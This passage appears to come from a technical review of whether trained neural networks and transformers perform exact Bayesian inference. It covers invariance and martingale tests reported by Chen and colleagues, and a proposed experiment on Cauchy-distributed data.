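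None of the networks did. Chen and colleagues ran each test on 5,000 problems, with records of 25 to 500 entries, and every test rejected the hypothesis that the average change in the probabilities was zero. For the basic network, the p-values ranged from 0.0002 to less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. The original and changed records have the same optimal answer, so whenever the outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong. The tests therefore show that the networks are not exact, a question that a good linear fit leaves open.

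A tiny p-value is weak evidence that the errors are large, because with 5,000 problems even a small average change can produce one. In the normal bandits, one variant of the network earned rewards very close to those of Thompson sampling and still failed the tests.

The two changes also test different things. Sorting the rewards leaves the posterior unchanged whenever their order is irrelevant, whatever their distribution, but replacing them does so only for particular families, such as the normal distribution with known variance. If the rewards had Cauchy noise, the posterior would depend on how they were spread around their average. Real rewards almost never arrive in increasing order, so training does little to make a network handle sorted records correctly.

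Chen and colleagues then rebuilt the network so that it could not respond to order. Sorting then made no difference, but the network still responded to the replaced rewards, so sensitivity to order was not the main problem.

A second test used the fact that a Bayesian can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. If a Bayesian currently gives an action a probability of 0.3, the average of that probability over all continuations, weighted by how likely the Bayesian thinks each one is, must also be 0.3. Two variants of the network could simulate such continuations. One failed this test in every setting, and the other failed in 78 of 80.

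These failures can't be due to a lack of room, because the sufficient statistic has only a few coordinates. The transformers could also read the entire record.

### The case nobody in these studies tested

The studies that train networks to predict sequences all use processes that have an exact summary of fixed dimension. None of them tests how the error changes with network width on a process without such a summary, such as draws from a Cauchy distribution with an unknown centre. Akdemir used a mixture of three normal distributions with unknown means, which has no such summary, but trained the network to compress whole datasets rather than predict a sequence.

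The work on factored representations comes closest in its design. It used transformers of width 48 to 480 and recurrent networks of width 32 to 256, but most of its sequences had eight tokens and the longest had 101. An experiment on Cauchy data would need sequences with more observations than the recurrent state has coordinates, and a comparison with the exact posterior at each length.
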